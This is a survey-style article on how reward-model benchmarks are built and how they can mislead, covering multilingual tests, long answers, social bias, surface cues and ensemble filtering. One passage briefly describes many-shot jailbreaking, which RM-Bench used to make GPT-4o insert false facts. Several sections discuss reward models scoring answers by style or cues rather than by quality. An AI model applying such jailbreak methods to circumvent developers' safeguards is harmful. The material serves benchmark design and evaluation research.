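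All the reward models did worse on average in the other languages than in English. Judges' accuracy fell by 3% on average and by 6% at most. For scalar models, the average drop was more than 8% and the largest was more than 13%. Models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, had similar drops. Some differences between languages were large. One scalar model built on Qwen 2 was right 75.5% of the time in Portuguese but 60.5% in Greek.

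A developer who only wants to rank reward models can still learn a lot from an English test, since English scores correlated at 0.92 with average scores in the other languages. But an English test doesn't measure how well a model works in another language, such as Greek.

Gureja and colleagues found that reward models did better when the translations were better, so translation quality accounts for some of the drop. Translation also limits what the benchmark covers, because the requests were originally written in English and people in Greece or India may ask about different things. The filtering narrowed coverage further by removing 62 of the 358 Chat pairs but only one of the 1,431 Reasoning pairs.

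The 800 translation pairs come from a dataset in which people rated five translations of each text. The easy pairs combine the best translation with the worst, and the hard pairs use two of the remaining three. From English into German, GPT-4o picked the better translation in 95% of the easy pairs and 61% of the hard ones. Here too, difficulty depended mostly on how close the two answers were in quality.

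### Long answers

Most reward model benchmarks use answers of tens or hundreds of tokens, but the chosen answers in *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) average 3,208 tokens. The benchmark covers five tasks, which are answering questions, answering from retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. The prompts come from existing datasets, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was used to remove unclear ones.

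The best of more than 20 reward models was right on 74.9% of the items, and the next three scored between 74.4% and 74.6%. Several of the same models score about as high on *RewardBench 2*, so these results do not show that length itself makes judging harder. The ranking did change, however, and the Llama-based Skywork model that leads *RewardBench 2* scored 71.5%, behind a smaller model from the same series.

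Chosen answers in the benchmark are also longer than rejected ones, averaging 1,463 tokens against 1,013 in the question-answering set. Huang and colleagues defend the difference by arguing that a long answer should be detailed. But a reward model that simply gives longer answers higher scores would still benefit from this difference.

Their second experiment isolates the effect of length much better. They had a model write answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and inserted either false facts or harmful phrases at different points. At the same points in the chosen answer, they inserted similar material that was true or harmless. This kept the two answers nearly identical and let them vary answer length and error position separately over 7,200 pairs.

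GPT-4o, used as a judge, became less accurate as the answers grew longer, and it missed more errors in the middle than at the beginning or end. A scalar Skywork model was less affected by length, but it was best at catching errors near the end. A benchmark of long answers should therefore vary where the errors occur. The experiment tested only one judge and one scalar model, so it cannot show that all judges and scalar models differ in this way.

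### Differences between users

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs built around differences in what individual users want from an answer. It uses an existing dataset that links each question to the user's earlier questions and to a list of points the user wants addressed. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the chosen answer to cover those points and the rejected answer to avoid them.

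People rated every answer from 1 to 5. On the user's personal points, the chosen answers averaged between 4.84 and 4.93 in the three subject areas, and the rejected ones between 1.44 and 1.49. The chosen answers were also somewhat more helpful, averaging at least 4.89 compared with at most 4.55 for the rejected ones, although Ma and colleagues say that the answers were equally good in other respects. A reward model could therefore get some pairs right by judging general quality.

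Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy in any subject area, at 75.94%. It scored between 97.8% and 99.1% when given the user's list of points, so the labels are clear to a judge with the right information. But in the main test the reward models received nothing about the user, not even the earlier questions, so much of the difficulty comes from missing information. When Ma and colleagues added the earlier questions to the input, accuracy fell. Accuracy recovered, and often passed its original level, when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of the user's likely wishes.

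Ma and colleagues then checked whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. They used six scalar models to choose among 16 answers from a small policy and to train that policy with PPO. A judge, given each user's list of points, scored the results. The table shows the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policy's answers, where 1 means both rank the models in the same order and 0 means no relation.

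| Benchmark | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Chatbot Arena, personalized set | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM, personalized set | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The evidence is too weak to support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that their benchmark is a faithful predictor. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The thousands of pairs make each model's accuracy precise, but the correlation still rests on six models. The least accurate model had 1.8 billion parameters and scored close to chance, but it ranked second in both best-of-16 and PPO.

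### Social bias

General benchmarks also provide little evidence of whether a reward model favors stereotypes. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) turned existing tests of bias, safety and morality into pairs. One of these tests, StereoSet, offers a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of the same short text. It yielded 2,123 pairs, covering race, profession, gender and religion.

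The study tested 27 models, 24 of which had published scores on the first RewardBench. Models with higher RewardBench scores were better at avoiding stereotypes about race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52, based on only 78 pairs). For gender the correlation was −0.37, just short of statistical significance with 24 models. The results therefore give no sign that models with higher RewardBench scores are better at avoiding gender stereotypes, but they don't establish that these models are worse.

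A single bias score can hide these differences. Ghazaryan and Dönmez measure a preference as

log-odds = log( p / (1 − p) )

where p is the share of pairs in which the model scores the anti-stereotypical text higher. A value of 0 means no overall preference. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model prefers the anti-stereotypical text in 60% of 1,000 pairs about race and 40% of 1,000 pairs about profession. The two values are 0.41 and −0.41, but over all 2,000 pairs p is 50% and the log-odds are 0. The model looks neutral although it is biased in both sets. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found this pattern in leading reward models, which tended to avoid stereotypes about race and religion but to favor those about gender and profession.

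Their study also shows that converting an old test into pairs can produce misleading scores. On matched pairs about everyday morality, the model with the highest RewardBench score of the five they studied in depth was right only 39.4% of the time, because the prompt didn't make clear what kind of answer was wanted. With a clearer instruction, the same model was right 99.6% of the time. A designer who added the original pairs to a general benchmark would have gained a new domain that looked very hard only because of its format.

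### Measuring coverage

Designers usually describe coverage with a count, such as 49 scenarios, six domains or 23 languages. The count depends on how finely they divide the material. For example, splitting translation into three scenarios raises the count without adding any prompts.

Researchers who test software agents have a more precise method. An agent completes a task by calling tools in a certain order, for example by finding a customer, looking up an order and canceling it. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, compare tasks by these sequences and ignore the wording of the request. They use three measures:

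- **Edit distance** is the lowest total cost of turning one sequence into another. Replacing a tool with one that does a similar job costs 0.33. Replacing it with a different tool of the same type, such as another tool that changes records, costs 0.66. Any other replacement, insertion or deletion costs 1. If one task ends by canceling an order and another by changing its address, but the earlier steps are the same, the distance is 0.66.
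- **The share of unique combinations** is the number of different short runs of tools divided by the number of all such runs. A low share means that the tasks repeat the same steps.
- **Entropy** is high when the tasks use all tools about equally often and low when a few tools dominate.

To build a benchmark, Keren and colleagues generated 2,000 plausible sequences, grouped similar ones and took the most central sequence from each group. A language model then wrote a full task around each selected sequence. Edit distance was up to 124% higher than in the existing benchmark they extended, the share of unique combinations was up to 111% higher, and entropy was 35% higher. The success rate of Gemini 3 Flash fell from 82–94% to 28–61%. The team also made the simulated users less cooperative and added misleading records, so wider coverage was not the only cause of the drop.

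Of the three measures, entropy is the easiest to apply to reward models. It is

H = −Σ pₖ · log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of items in category k, and exp(H) gives the number of equally large categories that would be just as varied. For the 12 helpfulness tasks in RMB, exp(H) is about 10.6, so no few tasks dominate. But the result still depends on the choice of categories, and it says nothing about tasks that are missing altogether.

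A counterpart to edit distance would need a description of each item that covers what matters for judging answers, which is more than the prompt's topic. An item about politics and an item about cooking test nearly the same ability if both rejected answers leave out a required emoji. Two items with the same question about politics test different abilities if one rejected answer contains a false date and the other is rude. The description should therefore include why the chosen answer is better, along with the task, the language, the length of the answers and any user preferences.

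Designers would also need a record of the comparisons that reward models face in use. A log of user requests covers only half of this, since a reward model in training compares the answers that a particular policy writes. With such a record, they could measure the gap in coverage as

gap = Σ w_u · min_b d(u, b)

where u is a kind of comparison met in use, w_u is its share of all comparisons, b is a benchmark item and d(u, b) is the distance between them. Suppose 90% of comparisons lie at a distance of 0.1 from the nearest benchmark item and 10%, perhaps those in other languages, lie at 0.8. The gap is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17. Another thousand items like the existing ones would hardly reduce it, while a few dozen in the missing languages might.

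Finally, the distances would have to predict how reward models behave. Models that fail one item should usually fail the items close to it, and failures on items that are far apart should overlap less. Malik and colleagues evaluated more than 100 reward models on the same 1,865 prompts, so their item-level results would be a good test of a proposed distance.

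## Writing answer pairs that are hard to tell apart

A benchmark can cover dozens of tasks and still be easy if its rejected answers are plainly bad. Designers can make it harder without changing the prompts by writing wrong answers that are nearly right, such as a correct answer with one fact changed, or wrong answers that look better than the right ones, for instance because they are longer and more neatly formatted. Planting errors also helps with coverage, because designers then know which answer is worse and can write hard pairs even for open-ended chat, where no program could check the answers. But planted errors may leave traces, and a reward model can learn to detect these instead of judging quality.

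### Subtle errors and three styles: RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both methods with three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly explains that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. The second changes only "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes it wrong. The third repeats the mistake and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. A reward model scored them 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66, so the error lowered the score by only 0.01, and the longer wrong answer ranked first.

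The benchmark contains 1,327 prompts in four domains. The last column gives the average accuracy of the model that led in 2024.

| Domain | Prompts | Rejected answer | Leader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | an answer by GPT-4o with planted factual errors | 69.5% |
| Mathematics | 529 | a wrong solution by GPT-4o | 60.6% |
| Code | 228 | a program by GPT-4o that fails its tests | 54.5% |
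| Safety | 441 | a harmful answer, or a needless refusal | 95.7% |

For the chat domain, Liu, Yao and colleagues took 519 factual questions from an existing test and had GPT-4o answer them. They then used many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with examples of unwanted behavior until the model goes along with it, to make GPT-4o insert false facts. Human annotators checked that the original answer was right and that the new one really contained an error, and the team dropped the prompt if either check failed. Only about a quarter of the questions survived. (The text of the paper gives 183 chat prompts, but its statistics give 129, which fits the total of about 1,330 in *AdaJudge* (2026).)

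For mathematics and code, the team paired a right and a wrong answer that GPT-4o had given to the same question, as in JudgeBench, so it didn't need to plant errors. GPT-4o also wrote both answers in the other pairs, except for the 284 harmful requests in the safety domain, where an uncensored Llama model wrote the rejected answers.

GPT-4o then produced each answer in three styles: its usual detailed answer with Markdown formatting, the same answer without Markdown, and a summary. The correct chat answers average 423, 351 and 40 tokens, respectively.

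### Reading the grid

Three chosen and three rejected answers give nine comparisons per prompt, which is how 1,327 prompts become the 11,943 items that other papers count. Here is the grid for one prompt, with invented scores in brackets:

| | Rejected, short (1.8) | Rejected, detailed (2.7) | Rejected, formatted (3.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen, short (2.0)** | correct | wrong | wrong |
| **Chosen, detailed (3.0)** | correct | correct | wrong |
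| **Chosen, formatted (3.6)** | correct | correct | wrong |

- **Normal accuracy** comes from the diagonal, where both answers have the same style. Two of the three comparisons are correct, so it is 67%.
- **Easy accuracy** comes from the three cells below the diagonal, where the chosen answer has the more elaborate style. It is 100%.
- **Hard accuracy** comes from the three cells above the diagonal, where the rejected answer has the more elaborate style. It is 0%.

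The average over all nine cells is 56%. This reward model can often tell the right answer from the wrong one, but it gives so many extra points for length and formatting that it scores a wrong answer higher whenever that answer is more elaborate. Each domain's score comes from the same calculation over all its prompts, and the overall score is the average of the four domain scores.

The rewriting can introduce label errors. If the summary leaves out the detail that contains the planted mistake, the short answer labeled wrong is no longer wrong.

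### Style and judgment in the results

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. The best, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, had an average accuracy of 70.1%. It was right on 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones, which is slightly worse than chance. On hard comparisons, its accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. A policy trained with such a model could learn to write incorrect but well-formatted answers.

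A low hard accuracy can come from weak judgment, from a preference for elaborate answers, or from both. A calculation borrowed from signal detection theory gives a rough way to separate them. Suppose that the gap between the chosen and rejected scores varies from pair to pair along a bell curve, and that style adds a fixed amount to the more elaborate answer. Then

content = ½ · [ z(easy) + z(hard) ]

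style = ½ · [ z(easy) − z(hard) ]

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. A higher content value means better judgment of substance. A style value of 0 means that the model ignores style, and a negative one means that it favors plain answers.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
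| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 0.35 | −0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training (2026) | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M (2025) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 1.75 | 0.23 |

The assumptions are crude, but for all five models the content value alone predicts the normal accuracy to within about four points.

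SOLAR had the best hard accuracy of the top 20 models in 2024, but mainly because it favored plain answers. Its content value is the lowest in the table. The two Gemma rows come from Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*. They estimated how each training pair affected the model's errors on the easy, normal and hard comparisons, reweighted the pairs accordingly and retrained the model. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and easy accuracy fell by 14.0, while the overall score barely changed. The retrained model relied much less on style but was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Ranking by hard accuracy alone would put it above the 2024 Skywork model, which judges content better.

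The last row, from Liu, Zeng and colleagues, shows real progress in judgment. Nine months after RM-Bench appeared, a model of the same size had doubled the 2024 leader's accuracy on hard comparisons. Written reasoning also helps. In work by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, the same 8-billion-parameter model scored 80.3% when it gave its verdict immediately and 88.2% when it reasoned first. RM-Bench is nearly saturated, but its hard comparisons can still expose style bias in a model trained on widely used data, as the ordinary Gemma model shows.

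### Answers to a different question

The adversarial pairs in Chat Hard, whose rejected answers mostly respond to a slightly different request, come from LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs for testing judges. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, made 134 of the pairs by taking an instruction I from a dataset D and looking up a close neighbor:

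I′ = the instruction I″ in D with the highest sim(I, I″) that is still below ε

Here sim measures how similar two instructions are in meaning, and the limit ε excludes neighbors so close that one answer would serve for both. A weak model, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, answered the original instruction. The rejected answer came from a stronger model or a person responding to the neighbor, so it tended to be more polished. For another 92 pairs, GPT-4 wrote the altered instruction. Zeng and colleagues found these instructions less varied, since GPT-4 often just replaced a phrase with a related one.

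They then dropped the candidates that most of a group of ChatGPT judges got right and checked the rest by hand. Experts agreed with each other on 94% of the final pairs, compared with 63% to 66% in two earlier datasets of human preferences. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 was right on 93.5% of LLMBar's 100 ordinary pairs but only 64.2% of the neighbor pairs. Its accuracy on the neighbor pairs rose to 85.4% when the prompt included some general rules and had it first write its own answer and a list of criteria, so part of the difficulty came from judges not knowing what to prioritize.

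Malik and colleagues adapted the method for the Focus domain of *RewardBench 2*. A language model made small changes to a user's prompt. The three rejected answers respond to the changed versions, and the chosen answer responds to the original. Malik and colleagues checked that the method worked but did not check every item.

Focus was one of the two easiest domains, so a slightly altered question does not make a hard pair by itself. Of the 21 leading models in their results, 17 scored above 90%, and the Skywork model in the last row of the table above scored 99.2%. LLMBar's adversarial pairs were much harder for the models of their day, partly because those models were weaker, but probably also because Zeng and colleagues removed the pairs that judges found easy. Focus has no such filter.

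For the Factuality domain, Malik and colleagues mixed ordinary answers with answers from models whose system prompt told them to make subtle factual errors. Two language models then separately judged whether each answer was accurate. An answer could serve as the chosen answer if both models found it accurate, and as a rejected answer if both found it inaccurate. The researchers looked at a sample of the results.

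This domain, where the best score is 87.9%, is harder than Focus, but the two judges limit how hard it can get. They are most likely to disagree about the subtlest errors, and the procedure discards answers they disagree about. If both judges miss the same error, a false answer can become the chosen one.

### Changes that should not matter

Designers can also alter existing pairs without changing which answer is better. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 such changes to the first RewardBench. Some are templates, such as putting ten quotation marks around the text or adding a random web link. Others imitate ordinary noise, including typos, paraphrases and speech recognition errors. The rest are specific to one domain, such as renaming the variables in a program. Most of the changes affect both answers equally, so a good reward model should still rank the answers in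 the same order.

All ten of the leading reward models they tested lost accuracy, whether scalar or generative. The scalar model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues also trained their own reward models, one in the ordinary way and one with an extra penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently:

loss = ( r(x, y) − s )² + α · ( r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ) )²

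Here s is the human rating of answer y, ỹ is the paraphrase, and α sets the penalty's strength. The table shows accuracy before and after the changes, averaged over all the changes that apply.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary training: before | After | Paraphrase penalty: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
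| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The ordinary model lost between 9 and 21 points. Some of the changes are unlikely in practice, such as shifting every letter of the prompt 13 places in the alphabet. Others may occasionally change which answer is better, since deleting a random word can delete a "not". Paraphrasing is much more realistic, and the ordinary model lost between 4.9 and 11.8 points from paraphrasing alone.

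The penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy on Chat and Chat Hard, even though most of the changes were very different from paraphrases. It also lowered accuracy on the original pairs in every category. In Safety, it lowered accuracy so much that the ordinary model was still more accurate on the changed pairs.

### Testing whether a change does harm

Accuracy misses cases where a reward model still picks the right answer but by a smaller margin, and a small drop in accuracy may be due to chance. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. It measures confidence as the Bradley-Terry probability m that the chosen answer wins. For each pair i, the loss of confidence is dᵢ = mᵢ − mᵢ′, where mᵢ and mᵢ′ are the probabilities before and after the change. The effect size is the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the losses. Researchers usually call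 an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

The significance test uses the fact that if a change had no systematic effect, a loss would be as likely as a gain of the same size. The program therefore gives each dᵢ a random sign, recalculates the test statistic (the average loss relative to its standard error) and repeats this B times. If c of the B rounds produce a statistic at least as large as the real one, then

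p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

If 4 of 999 rounds match or exceed the real result, p is 0.005. Zang and colleagues also correct for the number of tests, since testing ten changes gives ten chances of a false positive.

One study applied ten changes to the RM-Bench pairs, five to the prompts and five to the answers, and tested 26 reward models. On the chat pairs, 22 of the models lost a significant amount of confidence under at least one change. Translating the answers into another language affected all 22, with effects from 0.14 to 0.74. Replacing words with synonyms affected 20, while adding spaces around punctuation affected only three. The Llama-based Skywork model that scored 92.8% on RM-Bench had an effect of 0.55 for translation and 0.45 for synonyms, so its resistance to the style differences in RM-Bench did not make it resistant to other changes.

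A model can also pass this test without being good. The four models with no significant loss include tulu-2-dpo-13b, which averaged only 63.8% on RM-Bench in 2024. If a reward model's confidence is low at the start, it can't fall much. This may also explain why Zang and colleagues found reward models more robust in mathematics and code than in chat and safety, since many of the 2024 models were barely better than chance in mathematics and code.

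Zang and colleagues also trained policies with ten of the reward models, once under normal conditions and once with the changes added to the training data. The more vulnerable the reward model, the more the changes hurt its policy, with a rank correlation of −0.88. But they had picked five models with low vulnerability and five with high, and leaving out the middle tends to strengthen a correlation. They also trained the policies on the same RM-Bench chat prompts they had used to measure vulnerability.

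### Traces of construction

A hard pair tests a reward model's judgment only if superficial cues don't reveal which answer is better. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues noticed that in the mathematics pairs of the first RewardBench, every chosen solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, while every rejected solution puts it under the heading "# Answer". A reward model could therefore get all of these pairs right from the formatting alone.

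Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy in some cases from more than 95% to 73%. The format pointed to the right answer before the swap and to the wrong one after it, so the first figure is probably too high and the second too low. The calculation used above for style gives an accuracy of roughly 87% without the cue. Besides contamination, the format is therefore another likely reason reward models did so well on the Reasoning category.

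RM-Bench has a weaker cue of this kind in its answer lengths. In chat, the rejected detailed answers average 406 tokens and the chosen ones 351, perhaps because inserting false facts makes a text longer. In mathematics, where GPT-4o made its mistakes unprompted, the averages are 504 and 500. A reward model that favored shorter answers would therefore have an advantage on the chat pairs but almost none on the mathematics pairs.

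Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, searched *RewardBench 2* for such cues automatically. A language model read examples without being told which answers were right and proposed surface patterns as short programs, such as one that checks whether an answer has more than 300 words. The researchers ran each program on every answer, tested whether the pattern was linked to being chosen or rejected, and repeated the test on data they had set aside. They report the strength of each link as an odds ratio, the odds of being chosen (or rejected) with the pattern divided by the odds without it.

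| Domain | Source of the answers | Cues found | Example | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | special instructions | 195 | short bulleted list: chosen | 4.35 |
| Focus | special instructions | 163 | more than 300 words: rejected | 6.39 |
| Safety | both | 61 | apologetic words: chosen | 25.5 |
| Math | ordinary answers | 4 | "let me help you solve this step by step": chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | both | 3 | Markdown headings: chosen | 2.83 |
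| Precise instruction following | ordinary answers | 0 | none | – |

The two domains that Malik and colleagues built entirely by varying the instructions have by far the most cues, and the two built from ordinary answers have almost none. This supports the objection to constructed errors, although the domains also differ in size, and weak cues are easier to detect in a larger domain. The phrase in the Math domain is probably how one of the stronger models usually began its answers.

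Some cues are legitimate. In Safety, each item has one answer that declines the request and three that comply. Declining is correct, so apologies are common in the chosen answers. But the selection of items is a problem, because a reward model that always favored refusals would also score well.

The Focus cue looks weaker when compared with the right baseline. Of the answers with more than 300 words, 82% were rejected, but 75% of all answers are rejected because every item has three rejected answers out of four. Short length is a more informative cue, since an odds ratio of 6.39 implies that only about 42% of the shorter answers were rejected. If the lengths of the four answers were unrelated, a reward model that always picked an answer of 300 words or fewer when there was one, and otherwise guessed, would be right on roughly 45% of the items. That is well above the chance level of 25% but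 far below the scores of the leading models.

The cue also runs against the usual bias toward long answers, so it makes the items harder for a model with that bias. It would help a model that had learned this benchmark's patterns.

Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model on these cues, so their results show which cues a model could exploit but not whether any model does. In a dataset of sentence pairs that they also studied, one cue had an odds ratio of 10, yet neither of the two classifiers they trained on that data relied on it.

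### Removing the traces

RM-Bench balances the cue directly by using each style equally often among the chosen and rejected answers. A reward model that scored answers only by style would get all the easy comparisons right, none of the hard ones and half of the normal ones, for an average of 50%. This method works for any cue that designers know about and can add to both sides, but not for cues they haven't noticed, such as the extra length of the false chat answers.

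An automatic search like UNMASK can find some of these cues before a benchmark is released, but only those that a short program can describe. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their method can't detect differences in tone or topic. As a simple check, designers could also give reward models the four answers without the prompt. In Focus, nobody can tell which answer is on topic without seeing the question, so accuracy well above 25% would show that the answers contain a cue, but not which one.

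Others have tried to make the reward models less sensitive to cues, as with the paraphrase penalty and the reweighted training data. Some developers train models to score correctness and verbosity separately, so that length doesn't affect the judgment of correctness. Liu, Yao and colleagues found that the correctness scores from one such model, Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, separated right from wrong answers in the safety domain, but that the scores for right and wrong answers largely overlapped in mathematics and code.

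The cleanest solution is to collect mistakes that models make on their own, from the same models that wrote the right answers, instead of planting errors. In RM-Bench's 2024 results, natural errors in mathematics and code were also harder to detect than planted errors in chat. But designers then have to find the mistakes, and hard pairs are difficult to label when no program can check the answers.

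## Filtering for hard items and checking their labels

Benchmark designers can find hard pairs by filtering a large pool of ordinary ones instead of writing them by hand. In ensemble filtering, several judge models answer every candidate pair, and the designers use those answers to decide which pairs to keep. This works for any task with labeled pairs, so it may be an easy way to make a broad benchmark difficult. But the filter keeps more pairs from the tasks its judges are bad at, which changes the benchmark's coverage. It also doesn't distinguish hard pairs from mislabeled ones, because the judges' answers conflict with the label in both cases.

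### Three ways to filter

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect candidate pairs with provisional labels.
2. Choose several judges, preferably from different developers.
3. Show every pair to every judge several times, varying the order of the answers, and take each judge's majority verdict.
4. Count how many judges agree with the label, and keep or drop the pair by a fixed rule.
5. Have people check the labels of the pairs that remain.

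Designers have used three kinds of rule in step 4. Some keep pairs that weak judges get wrong, as Zeng and colleagues did for LLMBar. Others drop pairs on which nearly all judges agree, such as the 90% agreement rule in MMRB2, a benchmark for images and mixed media. Still others keep pairs of medium difficulty, which some judges get right and others get wrong.

Suppose four judges answer three pairs. All four agree with the label on the first pair, two agree with it on the second, and none agree with it on the third. A designer who keeps only the pairs that every judge gets wrong would keep the third. The other two rules would each keep only the second, because the judges agree with one another on the first and third.

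The agreement rule doesn't use the labels, so designers can apply it before they pay for annotation. It also removes many label errors, because competent judges tend to agree with one another against a wrong label. But it removes any pair on which all the judges make the same mistake, and such pairs would be especially useful in a benchmark.

A filter can also use one weak and one strong model. *VLRMBench* (Ruan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) started with 16,550 questions about images and had a small model, Qwen2-VL-7B, answer each one with and without the image. It dropped questions the model got right without the image, because they didn't test vision, and questions the model got right with the image, because they were too easy. This left 6,715 questions. It then kept only those that a much larger model answered correctly, which removed many questions with faulty answer keys but also any that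 were too hard for the larger model. After further selection and a manual check, 1,000 remained. This filter selects questions that are hard to answer, but it doesn't select for answers that are hard to tell apart.

### VL-RewardBench

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) used the strictest rule for *VL-RewardBench*, which tests judges of answers about images. They kept only the items that every filter model got wrong. The candidate items came from five existing preference datasets, two with general requests and three about hallucination, where an answer describes something that isn't in the image.

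Four small vision models (LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B) judged each pair three times with the answers in random order. All four were wrong by majority vote on 3,785 pairs. Li and colleagues chose small models deliberately, arguing that pairs selected because the best current model got them wrong would soon become easy and might reflect only that model's weaknesses. They argued that a pair several small models get wrong is probably hard for vision models in general.

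Three of the researchers then checked the 3,785 pairs, and two others reviewed what was left. They discarded pairs with a wrong label, two incorrect answers, a poor image, answers that differed only in style, or a question that needed more than graduate-level knowledge. This left 932 pairs, about a quarter. At the reported 65 seconds per pair, one pass through all 3,785 takes about 68 hours, far less than checking the whole pool would have taken.

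The benchmark also contains 318 pairs on mathematics and college subjects that did not go through the small-model filter. For these, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions from two existing tests. GPT-4o drafted labels for 1,204 pairs with answers of similar length, and people checked the drafts.

| Part | Pairs | Share | Small-model filter | Accuracy of the 16 models tested |
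|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 749 | 59.9% | yes | 19.1% to 72.5% |
| Reasoning | 318 | 25.4% | no | 51.1% to 70.5% |
| General requests | 183 | 14.7% | yes | 28.0% to 50.8% |

The filter kept only 183 of the 7,165 candidates from the two general datasets. The resulting benchmark is mostly about hallucination, especially about whether an object is present in the image. Of the 895 pairs with a tagged error, 59.3% concern an object's presence, 20.6% concern recognizing something such as text or a face, and only 6.7% concern counting. Part of this imbalance comes from the sources, since three of the five were about hallucination. Li and colleagues recommend averaging the three parts equally, which gives the general requests more weight but can't restore the kinds of request that the filter removed.

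The filter made the benchmark harder. Li and colleagues also drew random pairs from the same datasets in the same proportions. The filtered column below shows the average of the hallucination and general scores.

| Model | Random pairs | Filtered pairs | Relation to the filter models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 96.0% | 53.7% | none known |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95.2% | 61.6% | none known |
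| InternVL2-8B | 67.3% | 38.3% | none known |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B-ov | 66.6% | 26.2% | another version of a filter model |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.5% | 25.3% | was a filter model |
| Molmo-7B | 62.8% | 31.5% | built on the same language model as Qwen2-VL-7B |

The random pairs are too saturated to distinguish the two Gemini models, but filtering produces an eight-point gap between them.

### Scores below chance

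Qwen2-VL-7B scored 28.3% on the whole benchmark, where random picking gives 50%, because most of the pairs were selected from those it had previously got wrong. On the randomly chosen pairs, it was right two thirds of the time. It also got some of the pairs it had previously failed right, probably because its verdicts vary from run to run, so five new votes sometimes reverse the result of the first three.

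The filter also lowers the scores of models that make similar mistakes. InternVL2-8B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B-ov and Qwen2-VL-7B scored within a point of one another on random pairs, but InternVL2-8B led by at least 12 points on filtered pairs. Molmo-7B was the weakest of the four small models on random pairs but beat both LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL on filtered ones. Differences between these models' VL-RewardBench scores therefore partly reflect how much each model resembles the filter. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision belongs to neither family and still scored only 28.2%, so being related to the filter isn't the only cause of low scores.

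An older experiment shows the same effect on a larger scale. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four language tests with each of 18 models. Their procedure trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of the items, removes the items that most classifiers get right, and repeats. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

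Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly all models, but the ranking changed with the choice of filter, and models built on the same base as the filter lost the most. Phang and colleagues suggest that some of the instability is noise, because a few items can change the order when every model scores between 35% and 45%. They also found that filtering kept a disproportionate number of items on which human annotators disagreed.

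VL-RewardBench's filtering also undermines two of Li and colleagues' conclusions. They report that models fail mainly at perception rather than reasoning, with error rates above 67% on recognizing objects, compared with 41.8% on reasoning. But they had selected the perception pairs, and not the reasoning pairs, for being misjudged, so the comparison can't show which ability is weaker.

They also found that taking more votes improved GPT-4o but made several open models worse, and suggested that extra computation helps only strong judges. A simpler explanation is that the filter left pairs these open models usually get wrong. If a model is right on a pair 40% of the time, a majority of three independent votes is right only 35% of the time, because voting strengthens the answer the model already favors. On unfiltered pairs, which the same models usually get right, voting might well help.

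Distorted scores can still rank judges usefully. Li and colleagues had six judges choose among eight answers to exam questions with images. The judges' accuracy on the benchmark correlated at 0.95 and 0.91 with how much their choices improved the results of the two policies tested. Six judges is a small sample, though, and some of the benchmark's reasoning pairs come from the same exam.

### Pairs of medium difficulty

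*Agent-RewardBench* uses a milder filter. It contains 1,136 pairs that test whether a judge can recognize the better next step for an agent that operates websites, plans trips or acts in a virtual house. Ten models proposed steps, and the researchers formed ten pairs for each prompt. Three small models judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers kept mainly pairs of medium difficulty. Three graduate students then removed pairs in which the rejected step was correct and the chosen one was wrong.

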